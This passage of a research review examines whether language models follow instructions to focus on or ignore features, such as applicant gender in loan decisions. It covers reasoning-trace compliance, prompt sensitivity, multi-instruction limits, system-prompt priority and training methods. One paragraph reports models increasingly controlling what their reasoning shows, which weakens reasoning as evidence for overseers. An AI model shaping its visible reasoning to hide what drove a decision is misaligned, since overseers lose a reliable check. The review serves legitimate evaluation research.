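In a comparison run, the models had to explain their reasoning in the reply itself and apply the same rule there. Six open models followed the rule in 57.3% of replies on average but in 15.6% of reasoning traces. The best, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, followed it in 78.7% of replies and 25.0% of traces.

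Compliance depended heavily on the kind of rule. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model ever reasoned in JSON or entirely in capitals. When told to use fewer than five words to work out 10 + 5, DeepSeek-R1 began by discussing the word limit and soon exceeded it. Word-limit scores have a different baseline from the others, because the researchers set the limit at a length that about 20% of a model's traces would meet anyway. A model that ignored the rule would therefore be expected to score about 20%.

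Telling a model that its reasoning had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, but every model remained below 45%. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that followed the rules raised its compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. After further training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

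These experiments show that a model can obey a rule in its reply without obeying it in its reasoning. They don't show whether a model would use a forbidden feature in its reasoning, because all six rules concern the form of the text. The researchers also had to leave out commercial models whose developers hide the full reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are better at controlling what appears in their reasoning when asked to. This may make them more obedient, but it also means that reasoning that never mentions gender is weaker evidence that gender didn't affect the decision.

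### Does reasoning make a model more obedient?

Reasoning could help a model check its answer against the instructions or lead it away from them. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran IFEval on five Qwen3 models with their reasoning stage, or "thinking", on and off. Both runs used the same weights and user text, and only the final answers were scored. Thinking lowered the prompt-level pass rate by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

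Despite that small average, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse, depending on the model. For Qwen3-14B, thinking switched 4.8% of the prompts from fail to pass and 5.4% from pass to fail. It isn't clear how much of this switching is due to reasoning itself, because Senthil Kumar doesn't report how many prompts would switch after a harmless change, such as a paraphrase.

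Thinking raised the share of planning constraints that the Qwen models met by 5.3 points. These constraints apply across the whole reply, such as coordinating its parts. But the share fell by 8.5 points for constraints on exact details, where one stray punctuation mark means failure. Most of that loss seems to come from changes in answer length, since it shrank to about 2 points when Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length.

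He had sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen results, so the difference was bound to appear in those models. The real test was on four Hunyuan models, from the Chinese company Tencent, and all four showed the same difference. With thinking, they gained 11 to 20 points on planning and lost 5 to 10 on exact details, though their overall scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

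Thinking helped much more on the harder tests. On the ComplexIF tasks that a program checks, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 16.0% to 28.0%, though the replies grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around several constraints and check them before it answers. Thinking also improved the Qwen3 models' scores on Inverse IFEval, where the usual answer is wrong.

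Whether thinking is on or off also affects how to read a published score. Qwen reports 76.5% on IFBench for Qwen3.5-27B, but Xu and colleagues measured 44.0% with thinking off. Other differences between the two runs may explain part of the gap. Still, a company that turns thinking off to save money shouldn't rely on a score obtained with it on. It also can't assume that asking a model not to reason will stop it, since *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep thinking when told not to.

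A model can mention an instruction in its reasoning and still not follow it in its answer. Senthil Kumar used a search-ranking program to score how closely the most relevant passage of each reasoning trace matched the constraint. For planning constraints, these scores had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). On average, the match was closest when the model failed with thinking on but had passed with it off. The program measures relevance, not the quality of the reasoning, so a trace could score highly even if the model misunderstood the rule.

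### Do the two abilities go together?

Tests that check only the output mostly rank models in a similar order. Xu and colleagues measured this with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.92 between the two parts of ComplexIF. It was 0.82 between IFBench and ComplexIF's program-checked part, but that figure comes from only seven models.

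The agreement can fail when the rules cover how a model works as well as how its reply looks. On IFBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 59%, according to Ai2. The order was reversed on Harness-IF, whose rules include running a check whenever a configuration changes. Claude scored 85.9%, GPT-5.5 83.1% and Gemini 75.4%. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, and another model did most of the grading in Harness-IF. But a company that chose a programming assistant by its IFBench score would have ranked these three in the wrong order.

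None of these studies measured whether instruction-following scores correlate with obedience to an instruction to ignore something. The closest evidence is a comparison of separate results for the same model. GPT-5.2 scored 94.8% on IFEval but usually failed when Sun, Bai and Dredze told it to ignore a plausible false passage and answer from memory. A high IFEval score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore a document when told to, but one model can't show whether the two abilities usually go together, because models with lower IFEval scores might do even worse.

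Measuring the correlation would require running both kinds of test on many models of widely varying ability. The leading models' IFEval scores are so close together that comparing only those models could easily miss a real relationship. A correlation across all models could also mislead, since larger models may do better on both tests simply because they are more capable. The bank needs to know whether, of two equally capable models, the one with the higher IFEval score also makes decisions that stay closer to the blind baseline.

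## How much do wording, position and the number of instructions matter?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when someone rewords or rearranges a prompt without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "ignore" with "disregard". A user wants the answer to stay the same in that case, but to change when "focus on" becomes "ignore". Low sensitivity doesn't show that a model follows instructions, because a model that ignores them also has low sensitivity.

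Suppose a model has to label the first section's scathing review of a Spielberg film. A model that obeys will answer "positive" if the user says to go by the director's name and "negative" if the user says to ignore it. The table below is invented and words each instruction in two ways.

| Instruction | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go only by the director's name" | positive | negative | positive |
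| "Let the director's name alone decide" | positive | negative | negative |
| "Ignore the director's name" | negative | negative | negative |
| "Pay no attention to who directed it" | negative | negative | positive |

Rewording never changes the answers of models A and B, so both have zero prompt sensitivity, but only model A follows the instructions. Model B judges the review by its tone whatever the user says, so it would get a perfect score on a test that only reworded "ignore the director's name". Model C's answers change with the wording but not reliably with the meaning. A test has to change both the wording and the meaning of the instructions to tell the three models apart.

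Most research on wording uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. A model that disregards a word limit usually fails the check, so model B's trick wouldn't work there. But the results don't directly show how wording affects an instruction like "ignore the applicant's gender". Wording can matter for that kind of instruction too, since it determined which party GPT-4.1 favoured in Christian and Mazor's disputes.

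### Ten versions of one request

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested how well models cope with small changes to a request. They started with the 541 prompts of IFEval, the test of checkable instructions from the previous section, and had a language model write nine close variants of each:

- Three reword the request.
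- Three add a harmless extra requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs.
- Three change a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or change the task if there is no such detail to adjust.

Their measure gives credit only if the model passes every version:

reliable@k = (cases where the model passes all k versions) / (all cases)

GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions in only 78.4% of cases. The score of Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

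Some of this drop is expected, because passing all ten versions is harder than passing one, even if no version is harder than the original. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰ = 66% of cases. If it always failed on the same cases, it would pass all ten in 95.9%. The real figure is in between, so some cases were probably hard in most versions while others failed only in particular versions. Only the second kind of failure shows sensitivity. The calculation also assumes that the variants are as easy as the originals, but "around 450 words" is a harder target than "at least 400".

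Rewording caused fewer failures than the other changes. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% for changed details and 86.5% for added requirements. Rephrasing a working instruction for a strong model is therefore fairly low-risk, at least with simple rules of this kind. Even a small change to a number can matter, though. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" words made many replies fail.

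Models also rank differently on reliability than on accuracy on a single version. Gemma 3 27B came 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th on all ten versions. Of the remedies Dong and colleagues tried, generating several answers and rejecting unsuitable ones worked best. It made the small Qwen3-4B more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model without this help.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

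*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that minor formatting changes, to spacing, separators and capital letters, moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the listed options, and another looks for an exact form of words. Either method can mark a right answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to express it differently. The researchers tested seven models on six question sets, using 12 versions of the prompts. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts when they compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether each answer was correct,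 the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

However, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human reviewers graded the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each set, and for only 73% of the questions were the answers right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 52%. The models always chose their most likely words, so ordinary randomness is unlikely to explain the changes. A researcher who wants to rank models can accept them because gains and losses largely cancel out, but the bank employee can't, because each answer decides a different person's loan.

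A model can be too lenient as a judge. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) checked replies to prompts with ten instructions. A program found that 21.3% of the replies followed all ten, but GPT-4o, as judge, put the figure at 65.7%. A judge that overlooks failures could make a model look insensitive to wording.

### Ten instructions at once

A model that follows each instruction 95% of the time will often break at least one of them. If its failures are independent, the chance that it follows all of them is:

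P(all n followed) = pⁿ

Here p is the chance of following one instruction and n is the number of instructions. With ten instructions at 95% each, the chance of following all of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 20, it is about 36%. To follow all ten 95% of the time, a model would need to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

The measured results are worse than this example. Harada and colleagues gave models the same 216 writing tasks with between one and ten compatible instructions, so the difficulty of the tasks stayed the same. In their comparison of scoring methods, 57.4% of replies followed all five instructions and 21.3% followed all ten. If the success rate per instruction had stayed constant, 0.574² = 33% would have followed all ten. Each instruction therefore seems to become harder to follow as more are added, although the prompts with ten instructions may also have contained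 more of the difficult kinds.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. The average success rate for each constraint fits a simple formula, where k is the number of constraints in the prompt:

success rate per constraint = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

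With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and met all eight in 5.7% of replies. GPT-5.5, the best model, first fell below half at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. These constraints are harder than most business rules, since the models met even a single one only about 71% of the time, so seven isn't a general limit.

The average results don't fit Vasileva's description of the failures as nearly independent. If models met each constraint independently 41% of the time, they would meet all eight in 0.08% of replies, not 5.7%. One likely reason for the gap is that the average mixes strong models, which often meet every constraint, with weak ones, which almost never do. In some models, failures also seem to occur together. DeepSeek V4 Pro met 22.4% of the individual constraints and met all of them in 22.4% of replies, which suggests that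 it often met either all or none. It also left out the markers around its final answer in about a quarter of its replies, so the program may have checked the model's working along with its answer.

Planning the reply before writing it didn't help the models follow more constraints. Reviewing the reply afterwards, or taking the best of five attempts, let them follow one or two more. Each added constraint reduced compliance with structural constraints twice as much as compliance with constraints on individual words.

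Models can follow many more rules when the rules are very simple. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. It could follow 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about half as many when it had to replace every word. Even 95% is too low for a user who needs every replacement to be right, because if each of 37 rules applied once and the errors were independent, only about 15% of texts would contain no mistake.

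Recent models also fail to follow every instruction when given larger numbers of them. Eliav gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules about things like length and required words. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that followed them all. A model could follow most of the rules and still get this result, since one that followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in under 2% of replies. But at 99% per rule, about 45% of replies would have been perfect. Each model wrote 160 replies with 80 rules, so its success rate per rule must have been below 99%.

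An instruction's position in the list can also matter. It made almost no difference with Vasileva's 12 constraints. In a 2025 test that Kutomanov reviews, models had to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. When the list had 150 to 200 words, though, they missed the later ones noticeably more often. With longer lists, the failures were spread evenly. The best of the 20 models included 68% of the words on the 500-word list.

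None of these tests asked a model to ignore a feature, but "ignore the applicant's gender" is often one line in a long prompt. Qi and colleagues found that models generally performed worse on the system prompts of real agents as the prompts got longer or contained more requirements. They suggest breaking a long instruction into smaller tasks. The bank, for example, could use one prompt to make the decision from the permitted information and a second to format the letter.

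### Forgetting an instruction during a demanding task

A single instruction can also fail because the model has other work to do. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, compares this to prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later. She took 90 prompts that combined a writing task with a formatting rule, and added a second task at the end. The table shows how often three models followed the formatting rule, in per cent.

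| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| One maths problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three maths problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five maths problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| Summarising a news article | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

The extra work lowered compliance in every case, though not steadily. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the reply. With one added maths problem, DeepSeek's success at ending on a required phrase fell by 50 percentage points, while all three models still largely obeyed bans on certain words. Mittal suggests this is because a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase isn't due until hundreds of words later. These figures are rough because there were only six prompts for each type of rule.

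Some of the failures may come from ambiguous prompts rather than forgetting. If a prompt asks for an essay ending in a certain phrase and then adds a maths problem, a model could reasonably end the essay with the phrase and solve the problem underneath. The program would count that as a failure because the phrase isn't at the very end of the reply.

The strength of prohibitions here also contrasts with the long conversations in the section on if-then rules, where Mistral Large 3 gradually stopped obeying prohibitions but kept meeting requirements. A model may easily obey a ban within one reply and still stop obeying it over 25 turns, so the result here doesn't assure a user that a model will keep ignoring gender through a long series of applications.

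Mittal then put the formatting rule under a heading that called it important and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But the new prompts also left out the original writing task, which gave the models less to do, so the experiment can't show how much the reminder contributed. A 2024 test that Kutomanov describes is better evidence. Users added formatting requirements over conversations of up to 20 turns, and repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share of them that models met by an average of 22 percentage points.

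The formatting rules could also harm the main task. o4-mini solved 93% of single maths problems without a rule and 86% with one. Mittal highlights a fall to 27%, but that figure comes from prompts with three problems, so the number of problems may explain part of the fall.

### Reciting an instruction without following it

A model that breaks an instruction from earlier in a conversation may still be able to repeat it. Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, built about 1,100 conversations in which the right response depends on earlier turns. In some, the user asks the model to keep exam results or a health condition secret, then later asks for help that might lead it to mention them. In others, the user asks the model to repeat a particular instruction, such as the third.

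GPT-4o repeated instructions well, with 61% of its answers matching the original word for word, but its scores fell on five of the nine task types as the conversations grew longer. Han concludes that the main problem is applying the instructions, not remembering them. In TriggerBench, too, GPT-4o could answer questions about facts it had failed to act on. But Han compares average scores, so we can't tell whether the model could have repeated the particular instruction it broke.

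Han also examined Llama 3.2's attention in two failures and found that it was mostly on the latest message, with little on the earlier instruction, but two cases are too few to establish that this caused the failures. In the experiments on forbidden words, Rana found that attention to the instruction looked much the same in failures and successes.

Earlier replies that break an instruction can also make a model less likely to follow it. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told 13 models to give the same answer, such as "USA", to every question. They then inserted up to 50 earlier replies in which the model appeared to have answered "EU", and asked a new question. Averaged over several such instructions and all conversation lengths, compliance ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 49%. Compliance did not correlate significantly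 with scores on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark.

Models resisted the pattern better when the replies were longer and more varied, such as when they had to translate into Russian after a series of French translations. GPT-5.2 followed such instructions 57% of the time without reasoning and 92% with it. The content of the required answer also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the fixed-answer instructions that agreed with its training, such as to say that the earth is round, but only 6% of those that told it to say the opposite.

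The right response is debatable, because a user who accepts "EU" 50 times without complaint might seem to have dropped the original request. Still, the results suggest that one lapse can lead to more. If a model mentions gender in its first few loan decisions, those decisions become examples for the rest. Starting a new conversation for each application avoids this.

### System messages, user messages and appeals to authority

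Companies often put their rules in the system message and expect them to override what users type. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested this with pairs of contradictory instructions. For example, the system message might contain an instruction to write at least ten sentences, while the user asks for fewer than five. The researchers combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs, and each instruction in a pair had priority in half of the prompts.

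The six models, all from 2024, followed a single instruction between 75% and 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the system and user messages conflicted, they followed the system message in only 10% to 46% of replies on average, and they seldom pointed out the conflict. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised GPT-4o's rate on short prompts from 47% to 64%.

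The researchers then put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to different sources: a company's chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. They measured how often the source with more standing prevailed:

priority adherence = (replies that follow only the priority instruction) / (replies that follow exactly one of the two)

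| Model | System over user (%) | Chief executive over intern (%) | *Nature* over blog (%) | Majority over minority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14 | 54 | 57 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 32 | 37 | 62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 70 | 73 | 78 |

All three social cues produced higher scores than the system message. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn about authority and consensus from the vast amounts of text in pretraining, but learn to distinguish system messages from user messages only in later training.

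A model that ignored priority would score 50%, because each instruction had priority half the time. Qwen scored 14%, which means it strongly favored the user's message, perhaps because that message came last and contained the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern and the blog more often than the chief executive and *Nature*. Only the appeal to a majority clearly shifted all three models in the expected direction.

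Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, using a larger set of similar conflicts. She calculated how much attention to each instruction raised or lowered the logit of the reply's first token. The two instructions had opposite effects on the logit in 26% of conflicts between system and user and 16% of those between a majority and a minority. The system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 7% of cases, while the majority's contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%. So the model detected the conflict between system and user more often but seldom resolved it in the system's favour. The first token gives only a partial view of a long reply, and these results come from one small model.

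The bank could face such a conflict if the system message says "ignore the applicant's gender" and an employee writes "take everything in the application into account". The experiments don't show which instruction a model would follow here, because they used formatting rules and newer models may handle conflicts better. Placement can matter even without a conflict. When Eliav moved 160 rules between the system message and the user's message, two of the five recent models complied better with the rules in the system message, two complied better with them in the user's message, and the fifth did not change.

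## Can models be trained to focus and ignore on request?

Developers can train a model on examples of obeying instructions to focus on or ignore something. This changes the model itself, unlike rewording, repeating or moving an instruction in the prompt. Lamb and colleagues call their method Focus Instruction Tuning. They add a focus or ignore instruction to each training prompt and fine-tune the model to give the focus label, the answer an obedient model would give. The same text can appear with different instructions and different labels, so the model has to use the instruction to do well.

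### How the training works

The training prompts contain one of four kinds of instruction, where F and G stand for named features:

instruction = nothing, "focus on F", "ignore F", or "focus on F and ignore G"

The focus and ignore instructions come in ten wordings each, such as "Base your judgment exclusively on" the feature or "Completely rule out" the feature. About 5% of the prompts have no focus instruction, which helps the model learn the underlying task. The other kinds share the rest equally. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

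loss = average of [ −log P(focus label | task, focus instruction, text) ]

An example adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives the focus label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

One question in BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, is whether the man or the woman asked the technical question at the engineer's job interview. The text gives the answer in some versions but not in others.

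| Instruction | Label if the text says the woman asked | Label if the text doesn't say who asked |
|---|---|---|
| "Focus on the context" | the woman | can't be determined |
| "Ignore gender" | the woman | can't be determined |
| "Focus on gender" | the man | the man |

The last row makes the test informative because only "focus on gender" requires a different answer. "Focus on the context" and "ignore gender" always have the same label, so a model could treat both as "answer correctly" without learning what either one means.

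The training data must also prevent shortcuts. For one dataset, Lamb and colleagues had a language model insert either "Bayesian" or "Pineapple" into film reviews without changing their tone, and they made "Bayesian" stand for positive and "Pineapple" for negative. If 90% of the "Bayesian" reviews had been positive and 90% of the "Pineapple" ones negative, a model told to judge the tone could have scored 90% by looking only for the inserted word, and vice versa. They therefore made each word equally common in positive and negative reviews, so that either shortcut would score 50%. They set the predictivity of the genres at 1/3 for the same reason. They didn't balance BBQ this way, and the method still worked there.

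### What the models learned

Lamb and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. One test used the language-inference data, in which each genre of sentence pair is tied to an answer. The table shows focus accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four test sets that use the training genres.

| Training | Llama: ignore genre | Llama: focus on genre | Mistral: ignore genre | Mistral: focus on genre | Vicuna: ignore genre | Vicuna: focus on genre |
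|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 37.0 | 71.6 | 36.2 | 57.3 | 33.4 |
| Right answers only | 87.9 | 35.2 | 88.5 | 33.4 | 89.1 | 33.7 |
| Focus labels without the instructions | 72.0 | 55.2 | 72.6 | 54.4 | 58.5 | 50.2 |
| Focus Instruction Tuning | 86.5 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 96.3 | 78.1 | 89.4 |

The main comparison is with the models in the third row, which were trained on the same texts and labels as the models in the last row, but without the focus instructions in the prompts. The same travel text might have had the label "implies" in one example and "contradicts" in another, with nothing to explain the difference, so these models learned a mixture of the two. Since only the instructions differed, the gap between the last two rows shows that the models in the last row used them.

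The second row is a harder test of the claim that training teaches models to ignore. Models trained only on the right answers did at least as well under "ignore the genre" as those with Focus Instruction Tuning, because they had learned never to use the genre. Vicuna scored 11 points higher with this simpler training. A bank that will never want decisions based on gender may therefore not need a model that responds to "ignore gender", as long as it has good training answers. The distinct benefit of Focus Instruction Tuning is that the model can either use or ignore a feature on request.

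The models also kept an accuracy above 80% on three new genres when told to use the core feature or ignore the genre. They scored poorly when told to focus on a new genre, because they couldn't know which answer was tied to it. Their answers still changed with the instruction, which Lamb and colleagues count as a sign of control. But a model that had learned to avoid the right answer whenever it read "focus on the genre" would also change its answers without using the genre.

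With BBQ, the researchers trained the models on six personal attributes and held back three. Under "ignore" instructions, Llama's focus accuracy rose from 51% to 99.6% for the trained attributes and from 63% to 97.9% for the new ones. Under "focus" instructions, it reached 94.3% for the trained attributes and 83.2% for the new ones. Focusing on a new attribute probably worked better than focusing on a new genre because the model had already learned common stereotypes in pretraining, whereas the researchers had invented the ties between genres and answers.

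Here too, the model trained only on right answers scored 98.9% on the new attributes under "ignore", slightly more than the model trained with Focus Instruction Tuning. A model that succeeds on unseen attributes may therefore have learned to answer BBQ questions from the text, rather than a general skill of ignoring whatever the user names. The "focus" results are better evidence of a general skill, since the model trained only on right answers matched only about 25% of the "focus" labels.

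Rewording the instructions hardly changed focus accuracy on the language-inference data. ChatGPT wrote ten paraphrases of each kind of instruction. Training on ten wordings may have helped, because a model that has seen only one could learn to react to that particular phrase.

Lamb and colleagues also checked whether the training had damaged the models' other abilities. GPT-4o rated replies to 500 ordinary requests on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama's average went from 3.51 to 3.45, Mistral's stayed at 3.65, and Vicuna's rose from 3.46 to 3.50. None of these differences was significant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 29.6% and Mistral's from 29.4% to 29.0%. The MMLU result is weak evidence that the training did no damage, because guessing among the four options scores 25% and both models were only slightly above that before training.

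### Limits of the method

For every training text, the researchers needed labels for the right answer, the spurious feature present and the answer that feature pointed to. BBQ came with stereotyped answers, but loan applications don't come with an agreed right answer. A bank could take the model's own answers to applications with gender removed and use them as labels for the instruction "ignore gender", though Lamb and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest using automatic methods to find spurious features, and point out that users can name a new feature without retraining the model.

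Training works less well when features overlap. In another dataset, the spurious features were three kinds of resemblance between a pair of sentences, such as sharing the same words or repeating an unbroken stretch of text. The pair "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" and "The actor slept" shows all three. Llama did well on the two kinds it had trained on but worse on the third, perhaps because it couldn't tell the three apart. A loan application has similar overlaps, since a first name can reveal both gender and ethnicity, and a neighbourhood can reveal both income and race.

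In most of the tests, the software forced the models to choose from a short list of permitted answers. When the researchers let the models write their own answers to BBQ, the method still worked, with slightly lower accuracy on new attributes. Those answers were short, however, so they give little evidence about whether a model could write a whole credit report without letting gender affect it. The models had at most 13 billion parameters. In a separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones generally did better, so greater size may not be an obstacle.

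The training also teaches a model to discriminate on request. Once trained, Llama gave the stereotyped answer 94% of the time when told to focus on one of the trained attributes. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse, but argue that anyone able to fine-tune a model could already make it biased. A conventional method for removing bias trains a second model on the stereotypes and uses it to correct the first. This method matched Focus Instruction Tuning on accuracy but gave users no way to request stereotyped answers, which may be an advantage for a bank.

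All these results come from the models' answers, and a right answer doesn't show which features produced it.

### Opening and closing routes inside the model

In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to control which evidence a model uses by giving each kind of evidence its own adjustable set of weights. Their method builds on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that Lamb and colleagues also used. LoRA leaves a model's table of weights, W, unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two much thinner tables, A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 needs about 65,000 new numbers, compared with the nearly 17 million in W.

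FiLoRA splits this correction into groups, such as one for the meaning of a scene, one for visual appearance and one for sound. A gate between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each group:

new weights = W + g₁B₁A₁ᵀ + g₂B₂A₂ᵀ + …

gates = sigmoid( encoding of the instruction )

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An instruction such as "focus on the plot and ignore the poster" should open the gate for meaning and close the one for appearance. The gates depend only on the instruction and stay the same while the model writes its answer.

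The model is trained to give either the true label or a substitute label based on spurious evidence, such as a film's genre guessed from the colours and lettering of its poster. The researchers got the substitute labels by asking another model to judge from the spurious evidence alone. They admit that this other model may not have fully followed this instruction, which is the problem they set out to solve. The substitute labels matched the true labels in 59% to 68% of cases, depending on the dataset.

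The researchers tested the method on film genres, using posters and plot summaries, and on emotions in two collections of video recordings of actors. They measured two things for each gate:

gate movement = average of | gate under "focus" − gate under "ignore" |

gate sensitivity = average of | ∂ log P(right label) / ∂ gate |

Gate sensitivity measures how much the model's confidence in the right label changes when someone nudges a gate. On film genres, the gates for core features moved by 0.42 on average and those for spurious features by 0.47. The sensitivities also shifted with the instruction:

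| Instruction | Sensitivity to core gates | Sensitivity to spurious gates | Core divided by spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the core features | 0.184 | 0.071 | 2.59 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 | 1.14 |
| Ignore the core features | 0.069 | 0.153 | 0.45 |

Paraphrased and more complicated instructions gave similar results. The grouping also mattered, since assigning the groups at random reduced the ratio under the focus instruction to 1.08 and gate movement to 0.17.

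They also had models caption photographs. For a picture of a girl on roller skates, a model told to focus on meaning mentioned her phone call and the car park, one told to focus on appearance described her blue shirt and red wheels, and one told to avoid appearance called her "a person". The captions' scores for similarity to human ones stayed between 109.7 and 113.5 across seven kinds of instruction, so changing the emphasis had little effect on quality.

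### Are the gates evidence of what the model used?

Gate movement is weak evidence, because the training can reward it directly. Chung and colleagues add a term to the loss:

loss = −log P(target label) + λ × (α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …)

The researchers set α to −1 for a gate that the instruction should open, +1 for one it should close, and 0 for the rest. A gate can move in the intended direction just because this lowers the loss, even if its group contributes nothing to the answer. The researchers describe this loss term as weak and optional, but they don't report results without it, so it's unclear how much of the movement it caused. The term may also explain part of the drop with random groups, where opening the gate for "meaning" would no longer serve a consistent purpose.

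Gate sensitivity is more informative because it measures an effect on the answer, but the effect looks modest. On film genres, the sensitivity to core gates was 0.18 and the gates moved by 0.42. If the relationship is roughly linear, moving one core gate that far would change the right label's probability by about 8%, for example from 50% to 54%.

The gates control only the corrections. The original weights still process the whole poster, so the model can still use the poster's colours when the appearance gate is closed. A researcher has to change the colours to find out whether it does. In a test closer to this, Chung and colleagues removed spurious features and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. FiLoRA's predictions changed less than those of models with ordinary fine-tuning or only a prompt.

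The same team made such tests central to a related method. Han, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, warn that a gate can move without influencing the prediction. They therefore damage one kind of evidence in the input, for instance by masking the background of a picture, and measure the change while keeping the instruction the same:

reliance on evidence = average of | log P(answer | full input, instruction) − log P(answer | input with that evidence damaged, instruction) |

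This resembles comparing a loan application with its blind version when both prompts include "ignore gender". In tests on questions about images, telling the model to suppress the background made it rely less on the background, with little effect on its overall sensitivity to the evidence. This supports the claim that training can change what a model uses as well as what it writes. But the measure depends on damaging only the intended evidence, and masking a background can also hide part of an object that matters.

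### Turning up the volume of an instruction

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and increase the model's attention to the instruction as it runs. Each layer has attention heads, which take information from earlier tokens. A head gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. These shares set how much information the head takes from each token. Adding a bonus to the scores of the instruction's tokens increases their shares. The user or a program has to mark which words are the instruction, which is easy for a system prompt but harder when the instruction is in the middle of a request.

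PASTA, a method from 2024, lowers the scores of everything except the instruction in selected heads. Finding those heads can take thousands of test runs. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, introduced SpotLight, which works in every head but acts only when the instruction's share is below a target:

bonus = log( target share / current share )

If the instruction has 4% of a head's attention and the target is 10%, the bonus multiplies the instruction's weight by 2.5. All the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%, so the instruction ends up with 9.4%. With a 10% target, SpotLight helped seven open models follow every instruction in more of the IFEval prompts, with gains of 5 to 11 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B went from 42% to 51% of prompts, and Qwen2.5 72B from 49% to 55%.

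In conversations of five turns, where models tend to stop following early instructions, the average loss of accuracy fell from 18.2% to 9.3%. Users can get some of this benefit without special software by repeating the instructions at every turn. This cut the ordinary models' loss from about 20% to 5%, although SpotLight still scored higher overall.

In one test, which resembles a focus instruction, each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the relevant facts. SpotLight drew the model's attention to those facts, and Llama 3.1 8B then gave the exact answer to 59% of the questions, up from 54%. But the researchers already knew which facts mattered, and a user who knows that could delete the other paragraphs.

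### When the instruction drowns out the task

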